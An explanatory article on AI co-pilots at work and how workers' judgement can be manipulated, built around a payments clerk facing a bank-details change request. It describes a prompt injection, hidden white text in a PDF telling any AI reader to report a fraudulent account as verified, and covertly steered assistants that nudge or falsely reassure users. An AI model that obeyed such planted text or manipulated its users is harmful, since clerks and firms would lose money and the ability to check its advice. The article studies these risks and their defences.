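# AI co-pilots as partners in thought at work: protecting human judgement from manipulation

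## What is a partner in thought, and how can judgement at work be manipulated?

An AI co-pilot is an assistant that helps a person do their job, under that person's direction. It is usually built on a large language model, which is software trained on vast amounts of text to generate more text. Co-pilots draft letters, summarise documents, analyse data and recommend decisions, and many can now also take actions such as filing a form or preparing a payment. Some researchers want co-pilots to be partners in thought, meaning that they reason with the worker, using a model of what the worker knows, believes and wants, and strengthen the worker's own reasoning. Such an assistant can also mislead the worker, as can anyone who gains control of it. Research on this problem draws on aviation safety, the philosophy of manipulation, computer security, and experiments in which people take advice from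 machines.

### A request to change bank details

Suppose a payments clerk at a manufacturing firm uses a co-pilot that reads incoming mail, checks it against supplier records and prepares transactions for the clerk to approve or reject. An email arrives in the name of a long-standing supplier, asking the firm to send all future payments to a new bank account, starting with an invoice due that day. Money sent to the wrong account is hard to recover, but delaying payment to a genuine supplier also does harm. The clerk could make a bad decision because of deception from outside, because someone has steered the co-pilot, or because the clerk has adopted the co-pilot's own lean.

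In outside deception, a fraudster writes the email to fool the clerk directly. The assistant works as its makers intended, and may catch the fraud or miss it. The email probably uses tactics that also appear in *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulative behaviour by language models. One is false urgency (a claim that the shipment will stop unless the change goes through by noon), which takes away the time a person needs to cross-check. Another is faked authority (a claim that the finance director has already agreed), which replaces an argument with a false endorsement.

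With a steered assistant, the deception comes through the co-pilot. The fraudster might attach a PDF containing a line of white text on a white background, which instructs any AI system reading the file to report the new account as verified. The clerk cannot see the line, but the assistant processes it, and its summary states that the details match the firm's records. This assistant is compromised, meaning that an outsider has caused it to work against its user. The deployer (the organisation, usually the employer, that puts the assistant into use and configures it) could also steer it with a hidden instruction. So could the vendor, for instance to nudge clerks towards a payment service that pays the vendor a commission. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues tested steering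 more generally, giving volunteers an AI adviser whose hidden objective was to promote a worse option.

An adopted lean is a preference for one of several defensible options that a person takes over from the assistant, and it involves no lie. Suppose the email is genuine, and the clerk has phoned the supplier to confirm it. The firm's rules allow the clerk either to pay today's invoice into the new account at once or to hold it until next week's payment run, when a colleague can check the change. Both options are defensible. The assistant favours holding and gives honest reasons, and the clerk finds them sensible and holds the payment. Perhaps this does no harm. But the clerk may know that the supplier is small and short of cash, and might well have paid at once if the assistant had favoured paying or offered no view.

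The routes need different defences. Phoning the supplier, on a number already in the firm's files, protects against the fraudster's email. It also protects against the hidden line in the PDF, provided the clerk does not ask the assistant for the number. It does not protect against the lean, which involves no false statement that a call could expose.

An information threat is any message, document or advice that could lead a worker to a false belief or a bad decision, whether or not someone intends it. Computer security has a narrower and older idea, the semantic attack, which targets the meaning of information rather than hardware or code. *The history of the semantic hacking project and the lessons it teaches* (Thompson and Guillory, 2025) describes how a group at Dartmouth College studied such attacks from 2001 to 2003. The target could be any decision-maker, whether a person, a software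 agent or an organisation, so the idea covers both a worker and the worker's AI co-pilot.

Their main example dates from 1999. Three people bought shares in a defunct company, NEI Webworld, at 5 to 17 cents, then posted more than 500 messages under many names about an imminent buyout. The price reached $15 within a day, and the three made $364,000. They didn't need to break into a computer, because investors took the many names for independent confirmation. A clerk can make the same mistake with an email, its attached invoice and an assistant's summary of both, which look like three pieces of evidence but all trace back to one sender.

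### Co-pilots and partners in thought

Sellen and Horvitz (2023), in *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, explain what the aviation metaphor implies. A co-pilot converses fluently, has skills that complement the pilot's, can show some initiative towards shared goals and can take over tasks as a backup. Most importantly, the pilot, not the co-pilot, makes the critical decisions, holds final responsibility, and assigns and withdraws the co-pilot's duties. The pilot also understands the wider situation, of which the co-pilot's task is one part. In the payments office, then, the clerk approves the new account and is responsible for that decision.

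Sellen and Horvitz, who both work at Microsoft, draw on aviation's accident record as well as its vocabulary, and that record gives reason to doubt that the person nominally in charge is always in control. They build on a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, "Ironies of Automation". As machines take on more of the work, people become monitors, and people are bad at monitoring. In a classic study, even highly motivated volunteers struggled to keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. When something goes wrong, the monitor has to take over without a clear sense of the situation. In 1985, the crew of China Airlines Flight 006 relied on the autopilot during an engine failure, and the disoriented pilot lost control of the plane, which plunged 30,000 feet. Over a longer period, relying on a machine also causes deskilling, the loss of a person's unaided ability, which leaves the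 monitor less able to step in.

A silent subordinate is also dangerous. Sellen and Horvitz cite the 1977 Tenerife disaster, the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which junior crew were reluctant to challenge their captain. An assistant that waits for approval may therefore protect the clerk less than one that creates friction, meaning a deliberate pause, question or extra step that makes the clerk think before accepting an output. Sellen and Horvitz accept that machines can be more accurate than people at some predictive and diagnostic tasks, but they defend the hierarchy partly because it makes clear who is accountable.

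The phrase "partners in thought" comes from *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024), which contrasts it with the older idea of computers as "tools for thought". The paper calls for a partner that understands its user, that the user can understand, and that knows enough about the world for the two to reason on common ground.

"Co-pilot" describes a chain of command, while "partner in thought" describes a way of reasoning together, so an assistant can easily be a co-pilot without being a partner. Software that fills in a form to change bank details and waits for a clerk to approve it is a co-pilot. A partner in thought would need some idea of what the clerk believes, for example that a familiar name in the "from" line proves who sent an email, and would discuss that belief with the clerk before the payment went out. The same knowledge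 would be very useful to a fraudster who gained control of the assistant.

### Manipulation, persuasion and plain error

Most current definitions of manipulation contrast it with giving people reasons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influencing someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding. It describes rational persuasion as using honest arguments, so that people authentically endorse what they come to believe. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind paper by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), defines manipulation as deliberately circumventing or degrading a person's capacity to reason, either by exploiting mental shortcuts and biases or by misrepresenting information. Deception is the special case in which the influencer deliberately causes a false belief.

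Akbulut and colleagues class manipulation as a kind of persuasion, while *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) treats the two as overlapping categories. The difference matters little, because on both accounts manipulation works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning rather than by giving them reasons they can assess.

Akbulut and colleagues also separate harm in the process from harm in the outcome. They consider the attempt to subvert a clerk's reasoning a harm in itself, even if the clerk sees through the fraudulent email and loses no money. This distinction matters for testing because testers can count manipulative moves in an assistant's output before anyone has acted on them, while harmful outcomes show up only in what people go on to believe and do.

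Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) reviews the main definitions. If manipulation has to bypass deliberation completely, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, then guilt trips and exaggeration don't count, since their victims do deliberate. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which suits deception and framing effects but fits badly with nagging and peer pressure, because these are obvious to the victim. Radim Belohrad answers that only the intention has to be hidden. His version fits the bank-details email well, because the clerk feels the pressure of the noon deadline but doesn't know its purpose.

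Another account treats manipulation as trickery. In Robert Noggle's version, a manipulator tries to get someone to violate what the manipulator takes to be the norms of belief, desire or emotion. *Interpersonal Manipulation* presents this version as the most influential and then criticises it. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, classes it as influencer-centred because it defines manipulation by what the influencer intends. It therefore clearly distinguishes manipulation from error. If the co-pilot misreads one digit of an account number and reports a match that does not exist, the clerk ends up with a false belief and perhaps a lost payment. On this view, the misreading is an information threat but not manipulation.

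The hidden line in the PDF is manipulation on any of these accounts. The fraudster intends it, so there is no need to settle whether a language model can have intentions. The honest lean is harder to classify. If it is a by-product of how a company trained the model, nobody intends anything by it, so it isn't manipulation on an influencer-centred account. It may still count as manipulation on a hidden-influence account, because the clerk does not know that the assistant leans and could not easily find out. A speaker can also mislead by selecting which accurate information to give, a worry that philosophers raise even about nutrition labels. "Influence" seems the better word for a lean as long as the reasons are honest and nobody chose the lean in secret. The case for "manipulation" is much stronger if a deployer chooses the lean and conceals it.

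### Relying on an assistant

None of this would matter much if people checked what assistants told them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, or over one's own correct judgement. The idea comes from accident investigations. Sellen and Horvitz describe pilots who blindly accepted the autopilot's output, and others who failed to act because it had not alerted them. The clerk can fail in both ways, by approving an account because the co-pilot marked it as verified, or by never opening the email because the co-pilot did not flag it. The published version of *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* adds that a recommendation given before a person has formed a view can affect the decision differently from a critique given afterwards, and that people are unlikely to notice the difference.

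Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, argues that conversational assistants raise a further problem. People constantly check what others tell them for reasons to doubt it, and provisionally accept it if they find none. A fluent, well-organised explanation from a colleague takes effort, so it is some evidence that the colleague knows the subject. A language model easily produces equally polished explanations, whether they are right or wrong. It also has no visible commission to earn, so it doesn't trigger the suspicion people have learned to feel towards salespeople. Maynard calls these traits "honest non-signals" because they are real but don't carry the information they would in a human being. This is a hypothesis with testable predictions, and Maynard concedes that people might learn to discount an assistant's fluency much as they learned to discount advertising.

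Researchers describe the resulting errors in terms of reliance. Overreliance is accepting the assistant's recommendation when it is wrong, and underreliance is overriding it when it is right. Appropriate reliance avoids both errors, and it is different from moderate trust. A clerk who accepted every second recommendation regardless of content would rely on the assistant moderately but exercise no judgement. A clerk who accepted every recommendation from an assistant that is right 95 times in 100 would make 95 good decisions but have no protection against the five errors.

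As Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin point out in *Who's Aligned to Whom* (2026), all of these terms assume there is a right answer. The new account either belongs to the supplier or it does not, so relying on the assistant's verdict can be appropriate or inappropriate. Whether to pay today or next week has no such answer, so the two kinds of decision need separate measures.

### Measuring protection: discernment and suspicion

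Suppose two workers review the same 100 messages, of which 10 are deceptive and 90 are genuine. Worker A flags 8 deceptive messages and 45 genuine ones. Worker B flags 6 deceptive messages and 9 genuine ones.

| | Worker A | Worker B |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive messages flagged, of 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Genuine messages flagged, of 90 | 45 | 9 |
| Hit rate | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.50 | 0.10 |
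| d′ | 0.84 | 1.53 |

On catches alone, A is the better guard. But A also flags every second genuine message, and anyone can catch more fraud by suspecting everything. Discernment is the ability to tell sound information from unsound, as distinct from suspecting everything more, and a standard measure of it is d′ ("d-prime"), from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 0.5 gives 0, 0.8 gives about 0.84, and 0.1 gives about −1.28. So A scores 0.84 − 0 = 0.84 and B scores 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53, which means B discerns better despite catching fewer.

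The formula assumes that every message seems more or less suspicious to the worker, who flags any message above some threshold. Genuine messages form one bell curve on this scale, and deceptive messages form another of equal width, centred higher. The distance between the two peaks is d′. "Suspicion" here means how low the worker sets the threshold, which is separate from d′. If B became warier without getting better at telling the two kinds of message apart, d′ would stay at 1.53, but B would flag more of both. To catch 8 of the 10 deceptive messages, as A does, B would have to flag about 22 genuine ones, roughly half of A's 45.

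A catches two more frauds than B but raises 36 more false alarms, so as they stand, the firm should prefer A only if a missed fraud costs more than 18 times as much as a needless check. That may well be true for bank details, since a check can be a ten-minute phone call. Even then, the firm would do better with a warier B than with A.

Plain accuracy is a poor substitute for d′ here. B classifies 87 of the 100 messages correctly and A 53, but a worker who flagged nothing would get 90 right and miss every fraud. An assistant that attached a warning to every email could raise the number of catches just by making people more suspicious. A trial that reports only how many deceptive messages people caught therefore can't show whether they became better at telling deceptive messages from honest ones. However, d′ is unreliable when there are few deceptive messages. One more catch would have raised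 B's score from 1.53 to 1.81.

### Measuring influence when there is no right answer

There are no hits or false alarms to count in the choice between paying today and paying next week. Agreement between the clerk and the assistant doesn't show influence either, because the clerk might have made the same choice alone. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) starts from the usual assumption that in such cases the assistant does the legwork while the expert keeps the decisions that matter. To test this, Herdagdelen and colleagues used a coin flip to set which of two defensible options the assistant would favour for each participant and each decision. In one decision, described by Turner in *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026), participants chose whether to judge a farm programme by crop yield per hectare or by yield relative to costs.

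What Herdagdelen and colleagues call the flip rate is the share of people who choose option A when the assistant leans towards A, minus the share who choose A when it leans towards B. Suppose 80 clerks face the payment decision, and the assistant leans towards holding for 40 of them and towards paying at once for the other 40. In the first group, 30 clerks hold the payment (75%). In the second, 14 do (35%). The flip rate is 40 percentage points. If no clerk goes against the assistant just to be contrary, 35% would hold the payment whatever the assistant favoured, 25% would pay at once regardless, and the remaining 40% would choose whichever option it favoured.

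The same result can look larger when stated as a rate of agreement. In this example, 56 of the 80 clerks, or 70%, went along with the lean, but because a coin flip decided each lean, 50% would have agreed even if everyone had ignored it. With groups of equal size, the flip rate is twice the agreement rate minus 100%, so 70% agreement means a flip rate of 40 points. The 86% agreement that Herdagdelen and colleagues report for analytical decisions means a flip rate of 72 points.

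Like a steered assistant, this one leaned towards a position because of a hidden instruction. But according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), it also had to stay honest, leave the data unfalsified and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. A high flip rate therefore shows that the assistant influenced people, but not whether they weighed its reasons and found them good or simply went along.

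## What should such an assistant do, according to its proponents?

Proponents of partners in thought think an assistant should address the reasons behind a worker's decision, by finding out what the worker has misunderstood or overlooked and explaining it. Collins and colleagues made the most detailed case for such an assistant in 2024. The assistant would have to keep a model of what its user believes, which makes the proposal attractive but also leads to the main objection to it.

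### Three requirements

Collins and colleagues base their three requirements on what people expect of a good human collaborator. The first is that the assistant understands the user, including the user's goals, plans, false beliefs and limited time. The second is that the user can understand the assistant, which has to act and communicate in ways that people can easily follow. The third is that they share common ground about the world, which means getting the facts right and working from the same picture of the task.

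A co-pilot and a clerk can understand a task differently even when everything the co-pilot writes is true. Suppose the co-pilot marks a supplier's new account as "verified" because the account number in the email matches the one on the attached invoice. If the clerk takes "verified" to mean that somebody phoned the supplier, the clerk sends the payment without that check.

To meet these requirements, Collins and colleagues would rather have developers build in understanding, using explicit models of the user and the task, than keep training larger language models on more text, demonstrations and human feedback. They accept that scaling produces fluent imitations of human behaviour, but argue that it does not reliably produce systems that reason about the world or other minds, and that any understanding that emerges may be brittle. Language models would still have a place, for instance in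 interpreting what the user says.

The explicit models they have in mind are Bayesian. Such a model assigns a probability to each belief the user might hold, then revises those probabilities according to how well each belief explains what the user says and does. Cognitive scientists already use models of this kind to describe how people read one another's intentions. Some of these models also treat human error as the result of using limited time, memory and attention sensibly. For example, a clerk with eighty emails to read might trust a familiar name to save time, and an assistant that represents this reason can address it.

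The complaint about reliability is weaker now because it concerned the language models of 2024, and language models have improved a great deal since. The case for explicit models now depends more on the fact that people can read and edit a model written as a program, whereas nobody can easily list what a language model assumes about its user. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that some cognitive scientists reject the theories behind their models.

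### How WatChat finds a misconception

Their clearest example is a programming aid. *WatChat* (Chandra, Collins and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that a person who asks "why did it do that?" must have expected something else, so a good answer corrects whatever produced the wrong expectation.

In JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, adding two empty lists (`[] + []`) gives an empty piece of text. This surprises even experts. WatChat answers the question "why?" in five steps:

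1. The developers wrote an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) for part of JavaScript, and gave it 32 switches. Each switch makes the language behave as someone with a particular misconception would expect. The switches allow 2³² combinations, about 4.3 billion, and each combination stands for one possible picture of the language in a programmer's head.
2. WatChat searches for pictures under which the program would have given a different result from the real one. The search takes milliseconds.
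3. Many pictures pass this test, so WatChat ranks them by how likely a programmer is to hold them.
4. If several are equally good, it asks a question, such as whether the programmer expected an empty list.
5. It traces the real program and reports only the steps that the programmer's misconceptions would affect. Here it explains that the plus sign does not join lists, but turns each list into text and joins the texts.

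If the program p really gives the result r, WatChat looks for the mistaken picture M with the highest probability P(M) among those under which p would not give r.

A second version of WatChat explains Git, a program that stores the history of a project and lets people work on parallel copies called branches. A user might create a branch, delete a log file, return to the main branch and find the file gone there too. WatChat's leading explanation is that the command `git branch` creates a branch but does not move the user onto it, so the deletion happened on the main branch. This version also treats the user's behaviour as evidence. It ranks pictures by P(M) × P(p | M), where P(p | M) is the probability that someone with picture M would type those commands. Someone who understood `git branch` would probably have typed the command for switching branches straight afterwards, and this user did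 not.

To find out whether WatChat explains things as people do, Chandra and colleagues had 25 volunteers write 200 explanations of surprising behaviour in the two systems. The volunteers' explanations averaged 272 characters, WatChat's 297, and those from a late-2023 version of GPT-4 1,343. Four of the researchers, who did not know where each explanation came from, judged that 6% of the human explanations and 35% of GPT-4's contained an error. They found none in WatChat's, which was expected because its design rules out false statements about the language. The GPT-4 error rate is weak evidence about current models.

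Another comparison is more relevant to understanding the user. When the researchers kept the program the same and changed only what the asker had expected, the volunteers and WatChat switched to a different explanation, while GPT-4 mostly gave the same one.

Chandra and colleagues had not yet tested whether WatChat's explanations clear up anyone's confusion. WatChat can correct only the misconceptions that its developers have listed. The developers had missed one about Git until the volunteers' explanations revealed it. Adding it then took about ten minutes.

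### The same inference in the payments office

In the case of the clerk with the request to change bank details, the assistant might consider two possibilities. Either the clerk believes the email thread proves who sent the message, or the clerk has phoned the supplier. From experience with similar cases, the assistant might start by giving the first a probability of 0.7 and the second 0.3.

The clerk then remarks, "It came in the same thread." A clerk who relies on the thread would very probably say something like this, so the remark has a likelihood of 0.8 under the false belief. A clerk who had phoned would be more likely to mention the call, so the likelihood there is 0.1. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the matching likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

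P(false belief | remark) = (0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.56 / 0.59 ≈ 0.95

The assistant can now correct the clerk's mistake instead of giving a general warning about fraud, which would add nothing to what the clerk already knows. It can explain that a message in an existing thread shows only that the sender has access to the thread, and that a fraudster who had broken into the supplier's mailbox would have that access too. It can also suggest phoning the number in the firm's own files.

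An office is harder to model than JavaScript because no specification sets out what a clerk with a given belief would say. Collins and colleagues describe one way to estimate the likelihoods in a system called CLIPS, which infers people's goals from their instructions and actions. For example, if someone says "Can you prepare the vegetables while I knead the dough?", CLIPS can infer that the shared goal is to make pizza. It uses a language model to estimate how probable a sentence is given each possible intention, and an office assistant could estimate the 0.8 and the 0.1 in the same way.

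The answer also depends on which possibilities the developers thought of. The clerk may know that a thread proves nothing but be hurrying to meet the noon deadline. If this possibility takes 0.2 of the false belief's original 0.7, and a hurried clerk would make the remark with probability 0.6, then the probability of the false belief becomes 0.73 and that of hurry 0.22. A hurried clerk needs permission to miss the deadline, not an explanation of how email threads work. If the developers had left hurry off the list, the assistant would be 95% confident of the false belief and would give a hurried clerk the wrong help.

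### When the assistant may step in

Collins and colleagues treat the arrangements around an assistant, which they call infrastructure, as a separate design problem. These arrangements include when and where a worker should be able to consult the assistant, and which of them should attempt a problem first, given what each is good at and the resources the task requires. A firm might have the clerk record whether the change of account looks genuine before the assistant's summary appears. It might also tell the clerk at the end of the month how often the clerk and the assistant agreed, and who turned out to be right. Rules like these let an employer respond to overreliance without rebuilding the assistant.

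In medicine, Collins and colleagues imagine an assistant that represents the doctor, the patient and the care team as people with their own goals, beliefs and worries, and that combines more evidence than a doctor could hold in mind. It would revise its model of disease as biology advances. Like WatChat run in reverse, it would also write questions to test whether the doctor's understanding of medicine is sound. If a doctor began to over-rely on it, or patients' queries came in too fast, the infrastructure would send each query to the doctor, the assistant or both. They wrote in 2024 that no system yet met their requirements in medicine. They could point only to early components, such as probabilistic models of cancer data and query-routing schemes that had worked in simulation.

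### The same knowledge in a manipulator's hands

An honest assistant uses the 0.95 to choose a correction, but a fraudster who controlled the assistant could use it just as effectively to choose a reassurance, such as "This continues your conversation with the supplier from March, and the signature matches." Both statements may be true. The clerk's remark raised the chance that a reassurance about the thread would match the clerk's belief from 70% to 95%. If the clerk had mentioned a phone call instead, the fraudster would have known to drop the attempt before anyone noticed it.

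The 2024 paper by Collins and colleagues itself describes software that leads people to chosen conclusions. In its case study on storytelling, the software starts from a model of how viewers infer a character's goals, then selects events so that viewers draw the inferences the storyteller wants. This can produce plot twists, which often depend on the audience believing something false for a while. Misleading a clerk would involve much the same calculation, though a clerk, unlike an audience, has not agreed to it.

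Collins and colleagues concede that models of humans are "inherently dual-use" and that people can use them to mislead, surveil or manipulate. They also warn of assistants that seem aligned with their users while serving more powerful interests. Their paper offers no specific safeguard against such use.

*Identifying, Evaluating, and Mitigating Risks of AI Thought Partnerships* (Oktar, Collins et al., 2025), written a year later by a team that included three of the same researchers, gives a fuller reply. It recommends teaching users about the control and incentives of the companies behind their assistants, promoting competition among AI systems, and having people regularly think alone about how they use their assistants. Education might lead a clerk to wonder why the assistant keeps favouring one payment service, but it would not reveal a line of white text in a PDF. Competition protects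 whoever chooses the assistant, which at work is usually the employer. Thinking alone looks more promising, because a clerk who has already decided to phone the supplier is harder to reassure.

A stronger defence of explicit models is that leaving them out would not deprive a fraudster of much insight. A capable language model can also guess, from the remark about the thread, that the clerk has not phoned anyone, so a fraudster who takes over an ordinary co-pilot learns much of the same information. An explicit model at least leaves a record of what the assistant took the clerk to believe. If the assistant gave a 0.95 probability that the clerk held a false belief and then reinforced that belief, an auditor could see both. This only works if the attacker cannot alter the record, and the record would itself be worth stealing.

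### A framework for the risks

Oktar and colleagues include manipulation in RISc, a scheme that sorts the risks of thought partners by whether they arise in a single interaction, in one person's extended use, or across society. At each level, they separate failures of the assistant from problems in how people use it.

| Level | Failure of the assistant | Problem in its use | Proposed measure |
|---|---|---|---|
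| Real-time | Generic advice, such as steering a doctor towards diseases that are common worldwide but rare locally | Nobody can say who deserves the credit or blame | Analyse the conversation for the trade-offs raised and for who contributed what |
| Individual | Manipulation of the user | Weakening of the user's own reasoning | Test the user at intervals, with and without the assistant; collect the user's own reports |
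| Societal | Many institutions depend on one system that can fail or come under attack | Opinions converge | Track the diversity of ideas, for example in patents |

The tests with and without the assistant could detect deskilling, and the conversation records could show whether the clerk or the co-pilot first suggested phoning the supplier. The measures for manipulation are much weaker. Users' reports are a poor guide to hidden influence, since Sabour, Liu and colleagues found that volunteers exposed to a covertly steered adviser still called it helpful. The framework's example of manipulation is an assistant that nudges a policymaker towards policies that benefit the assistant's developer. The framework includes attacks only at the societal level, so it is less suited to the case of an outsider who turns one clerk's assistant against the clerk.

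Oktar and colleagues note that good evaluation may also require collecting more data on professionals, which could reduce their privacy and perhaps their employer's. They also worry that an effort to prevent uniform thinking could become a way of controlling thought. They leave such trade-offs to experts and the people affected, and stress that their list of remedies is incomplete. *Safe and trustworthy thought partners*, a page from the lab of Ilia Sucholutsky, who worked on both papers, lists manipulation, overreliance and deskilling among the ways partnership fails, and describes projects now under way to measure and prevent them.

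### Partnerships that last for years

The bank-details example covers a single remark, while human colleagues learn about each other over years. Collins, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Long-Term Thought Partnerships of Minds and Machines*, find that current theories are far from able to model this. Models of how people infer what others are thinking don't handle nested concerns well, such as those of a mentor who wants to help a junior colleague without embarrassing them. Most models of communication are limited to a fixed set of phrases, but close collaborators invent their own vocabulary. Models of joint action are usually designed around finishing one task quickly, but people also stay in a partnership because it is fair, they learn from it or they enjoy it.

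Collins, Wong and colleagues describe two unsatisfactory kinds of AI collaborator. One is easy to predict but adds little, like an assistant that lists theorems a mathematician already knows. The other makes up for the user's limitations but is hard to follow, like one that produces a complete proof the mathematician cannot read. They prefer a collaborator between these two, which might suggest a step that builds on the mathematician's sketch and leave the mathematician to work it in.

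After two years with the clerk, such an assistant might know which suppliers the clerk checks carefully and which checks become less careful on a busy Friday. It could then step in only when needed, which would make its warnings easier to take seriously. An attacker with access to the same history would know when to send the email. The dual-use problem therefore grows the longer the partnership lasts, and the 2026 paper, which is mainly a programme for cognitive science, does not address it.

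### Assistants that challenge the user

Advait Sarkar and colleagues at Microsoft Research think an assistant should instead challenge a person's thinking. *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey* (Sarkar, 2024) describes a history professor who asked the Bing chatbot how to evaluate the legacy of Thomas Jefferson. It replied with "the general consensus". Such an answer is neither correct nor incorrect, so rather than check it for errors, the professor's students would need to ask who put the account together, from what sources, and what other accounts exist.

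Sarkar argues that developers have inherited the idea that AI should be an assistant that completes whatever the user has begun, and proposes the provocateur as an alternative. A provocateur critiques a report instead of drafting it. It looks for weak arguments and unstated assumptions, offers counter-arguments, and may ask whether the report is worth writing. It could be a chatbot or a feature of other software. For example, a word processor could map the claims in a document and link each to its evidence, and a spreadsheet could prompt its user to state the assumptions behind a formula.

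In *Rethinking AI in Knowledge Work*, Sarkar, Rintel and colleagues fear that a person whose assistant summarises the email, drafts the report and makes the slides will end up as a "professional validator of robots' opinions". Their own studies found that generative AI can lead knowledge workers to produce a narrower range of ideas, think less critically and remember less of what they read and write. They acknowledge that the research is mixed, with some studies finding that AI helps critical thinking when people use it in the right way. Their tools for thought would point out tensions between sources and offer other interpretations of data.

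A provocateur can work with a much cruder model of its user than WatChat needs. "How do you know that this email is from the supplier?" is a good question whatever the clerk believes. Answering takes a few seconds if the clerk has already phoned to check, and the question may prevent a loss otherwise. Since the assistant doesn't need a detailed picture of the clerk, an attacker has less to exploit. But it will ask many unnecessary questions, and people learn to click past those.

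Questions can also be biased. If the clerk is deciding whether to pay today or next week, an assistant that raises three sharp doubts about waiting and none about paying today has favoured paying today, even without recommending it. A deployer could configure the assistant to do this.

Sarkar acknowledged that constant criticism would frustrate users and that nobody yet knew which provocations to show, how many or how often. Much of the supporting evidence comes from education. In one line of research, software that periodically asked students critical questions produced lasting gains in reading comprehension. Sarkar warned that such results may not carry over to professional work, where people are trying to finish tasks rather than learn. The essay itself offers an argument and a research agenda, but later experiments have tested assistants that ask questions or raise objections.

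Deliu (2025), in *Cognitive Dissonance Artificial Intelligence (CD-AI)*, goes further and proposes an AI that sustains contradictions instead of resolving them, so that the user has to keep thinking. This might suit a strategy team that has a month to decide. But the clerk has to approve or reject the account, and an assistant that prolonged the clerk's doubt would mostly delay genuine payments.

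### Should anyone call it a partner?

Collins, Wong and colleagues, who are themselves proponents, ask whether an AI system that met their requirements would deserve to be called a partner, since human partners each believe the other has a mind worth understanding and choose to keep working together. Collins and colleagues had already noted in 2024 that "teammate" suggests equal footing and that "tool" sounds less human.

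Other researchers want to stop describing AI as a teammate or partner. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, whose views *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) reviews, prefers the term "supertools". In his view, calling AI a teammate blurs responsibility and encourages designs that mimic human sociability, while calling it a tool keeps attention on control and reliability. Shah (2025), in *Oil and Water*, objects to "copilot" as well as "teammate" and "partner". Sarkar (2023), in *Enough With “Human-AI Collaboration”*, points out that nobody speaks of a carpenter collaborating with a hammer. Sarkar's main concern there is fairness to the people who label training data, some of them paid less than $2 an hour, whose work is overlooked when the machine gets the credit. Sarkar also wants AI to argue with its users, so one can evidently want an assistant that challenges people without thinking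 of it as a colleague.

The worry about trust has some empirical support. *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of the metaphors the public uses for AI, found that perceptions of AI as warm and human-like were associated with greater trust and had rapidly become more common. It warns that this may lead to overreliance, although the association cannot show that the metaphors cause the trust. In interviews for *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026), designers and developers described a problem with responsibility. One said that once the system feels like a collaborator, "it's not obvious who owns the outcome anymore". Interviewees still valued it as a partner for brainstorming, where the results were provisional and a person clearly had the final say.

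*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI employee, Heath Ledger, which matches invoices to orders and recommends whether to pay, much like the clerk's co-pilot. The researchers also tested the effect of labels by giving 813 managers in finance and human resources 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing planted errors. The documents were the same for everyone, but some managers read that an AI tool had drafted them, some that an AI employee named ALEX-3 had, and some that a human employee named Alex had.

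The label made no detectable difference across the whole sample, but it did among managers whose organisations already list AI agents on their organisational charts, who made up 23% of those in an earlier survey. In this group, the "AI employee" label lowered review accuracy by about 7 percentage points, from 44% with the "AI tool" label. The accuracy measure counts both missed errors and false alarms, and both increased, so the managers had become less discerning, not just less suspicious. They also assigned about 9 percentage points less of the responsibility to themselves and about 8 points more to the AI system. Requests for a further review rose by 22 points, from 50%. The "human employee" label had no comparable effect.

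*Adding AI to the Org Chart*, an article from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, describes one manager's organisation where an AI agent is named Kevin. When there is an error, people there ask why Kevin made a mistake.

This is only suggestive evidence about the word "partner". The effect appears in a minority of the sample, and "employee" is a different label with a different place in the hierarchy. Organisations that put AI on their charts may also differ from others in ways that affect the result, though Wiles and colleagues found that company size, industry and managers' own use of AI did not explain the pattern.

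A few researchers want people to feel closer to their AI systems. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), which is about military handlers of autonomous systems, argues that handlers should view these systems as teammates, whether or not the systems really are agents. It recommends that handlers take part in repairs so that they know why something went wrong, which seems sensible in an office too. It also recommends camaraderie, but that seems a bad idea where an outsider may have tampered with the assistant, because a clerk who feels loyal to the assistant has one more reason not to check it.

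Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, think the word "partner" implies too much distance between the user and the AI. They argue that AI now shapes attention and reasoning so closely that designers should treat it as part of the user's own cognition, with the user and the AI regulating each other. They recognise the danger that people will surrender their judgement, and they ask for justifications, signs of uncertainty and varied sources. But the clerk's best protection is to treat the assistant as a separate source whose statements may be false, which is harder when it feels like part of the clerk's own thinking.

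An assistant's label is largely independent of its design. Whether the firm calls it a partner, a co-pilot or a tool, the assistant can work out that the clerk has mistaken an email thread for proof of identity. "Tool" looks like the safer word for approving payments because it makes clear to the clerk who is responsible. For firms that want AI employees anyway, Wiles and colleagues suggest naming a person who is accountable for each agent's work, and setting review standards so that reviewers don't ask for another check instead of doing one themselves.

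## How far do professionals already defer to their assistants?

An assistant can strengthen a worker's reasoning only if the worker weighs its suggestions. A trial published by Herdagdelen and colleagues in October 2026 tested unusually directly whether skilled professionals do this. When a technical choice had two defensible answers, most of them chose the one the assistant favoured, which had been decided by coin flip. Results from studies of wrong advice are less one-sided, with some experts following bad advice and others overriding good advice.

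### The farm programme

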